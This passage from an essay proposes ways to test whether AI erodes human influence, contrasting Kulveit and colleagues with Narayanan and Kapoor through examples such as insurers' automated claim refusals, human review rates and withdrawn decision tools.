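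Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money it spends unsupervised. Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how fast people adopt AI for consequential tasks and how intensively they use it. These measures would all be useful, but an increase in them would not settle the dispute, because both sides expect one. If software decided 30% of an insurer's refusals in 2026 and 60% in 2030, one side could call it a loss of human influence and the other ordinary adoption.

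A better test is what happens after someone discovers serious errors. Suppose regulators audit 20 insurers and find that five wrongly refuse one claim in eight. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a few years later those five should have fixed their systems or returned the decisions to people, and the careful insurers should be doing at least as well commercially. If the five have gained customers and still wrongly refuse one claim in eight, Kulveit and colleagues' account would look much stronger.

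Regulators could fairly soon begin collecting figures on how often people review automated decisions. The 12 states piloting an AI evaluation tool for insurers could ask them each year how many refusals a person had read before they were sent. Employers' software already records which applications a recruiter opens. Armies have equivalent records but rarely publish them, so outsiders would still depend on leaks and witnesses.

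Researchers could also check who now makes the decisions once made with tools that institutions have withdrawn. For Houston's teachers, they would check whether principals judge each case or a newer score has replaced the old one. For Oregon's families, they would measure how often staff depart from whatever guidance replaced the old tool. Following a few dozen such cases for about five years would show how often people resume making the decisions themselves.
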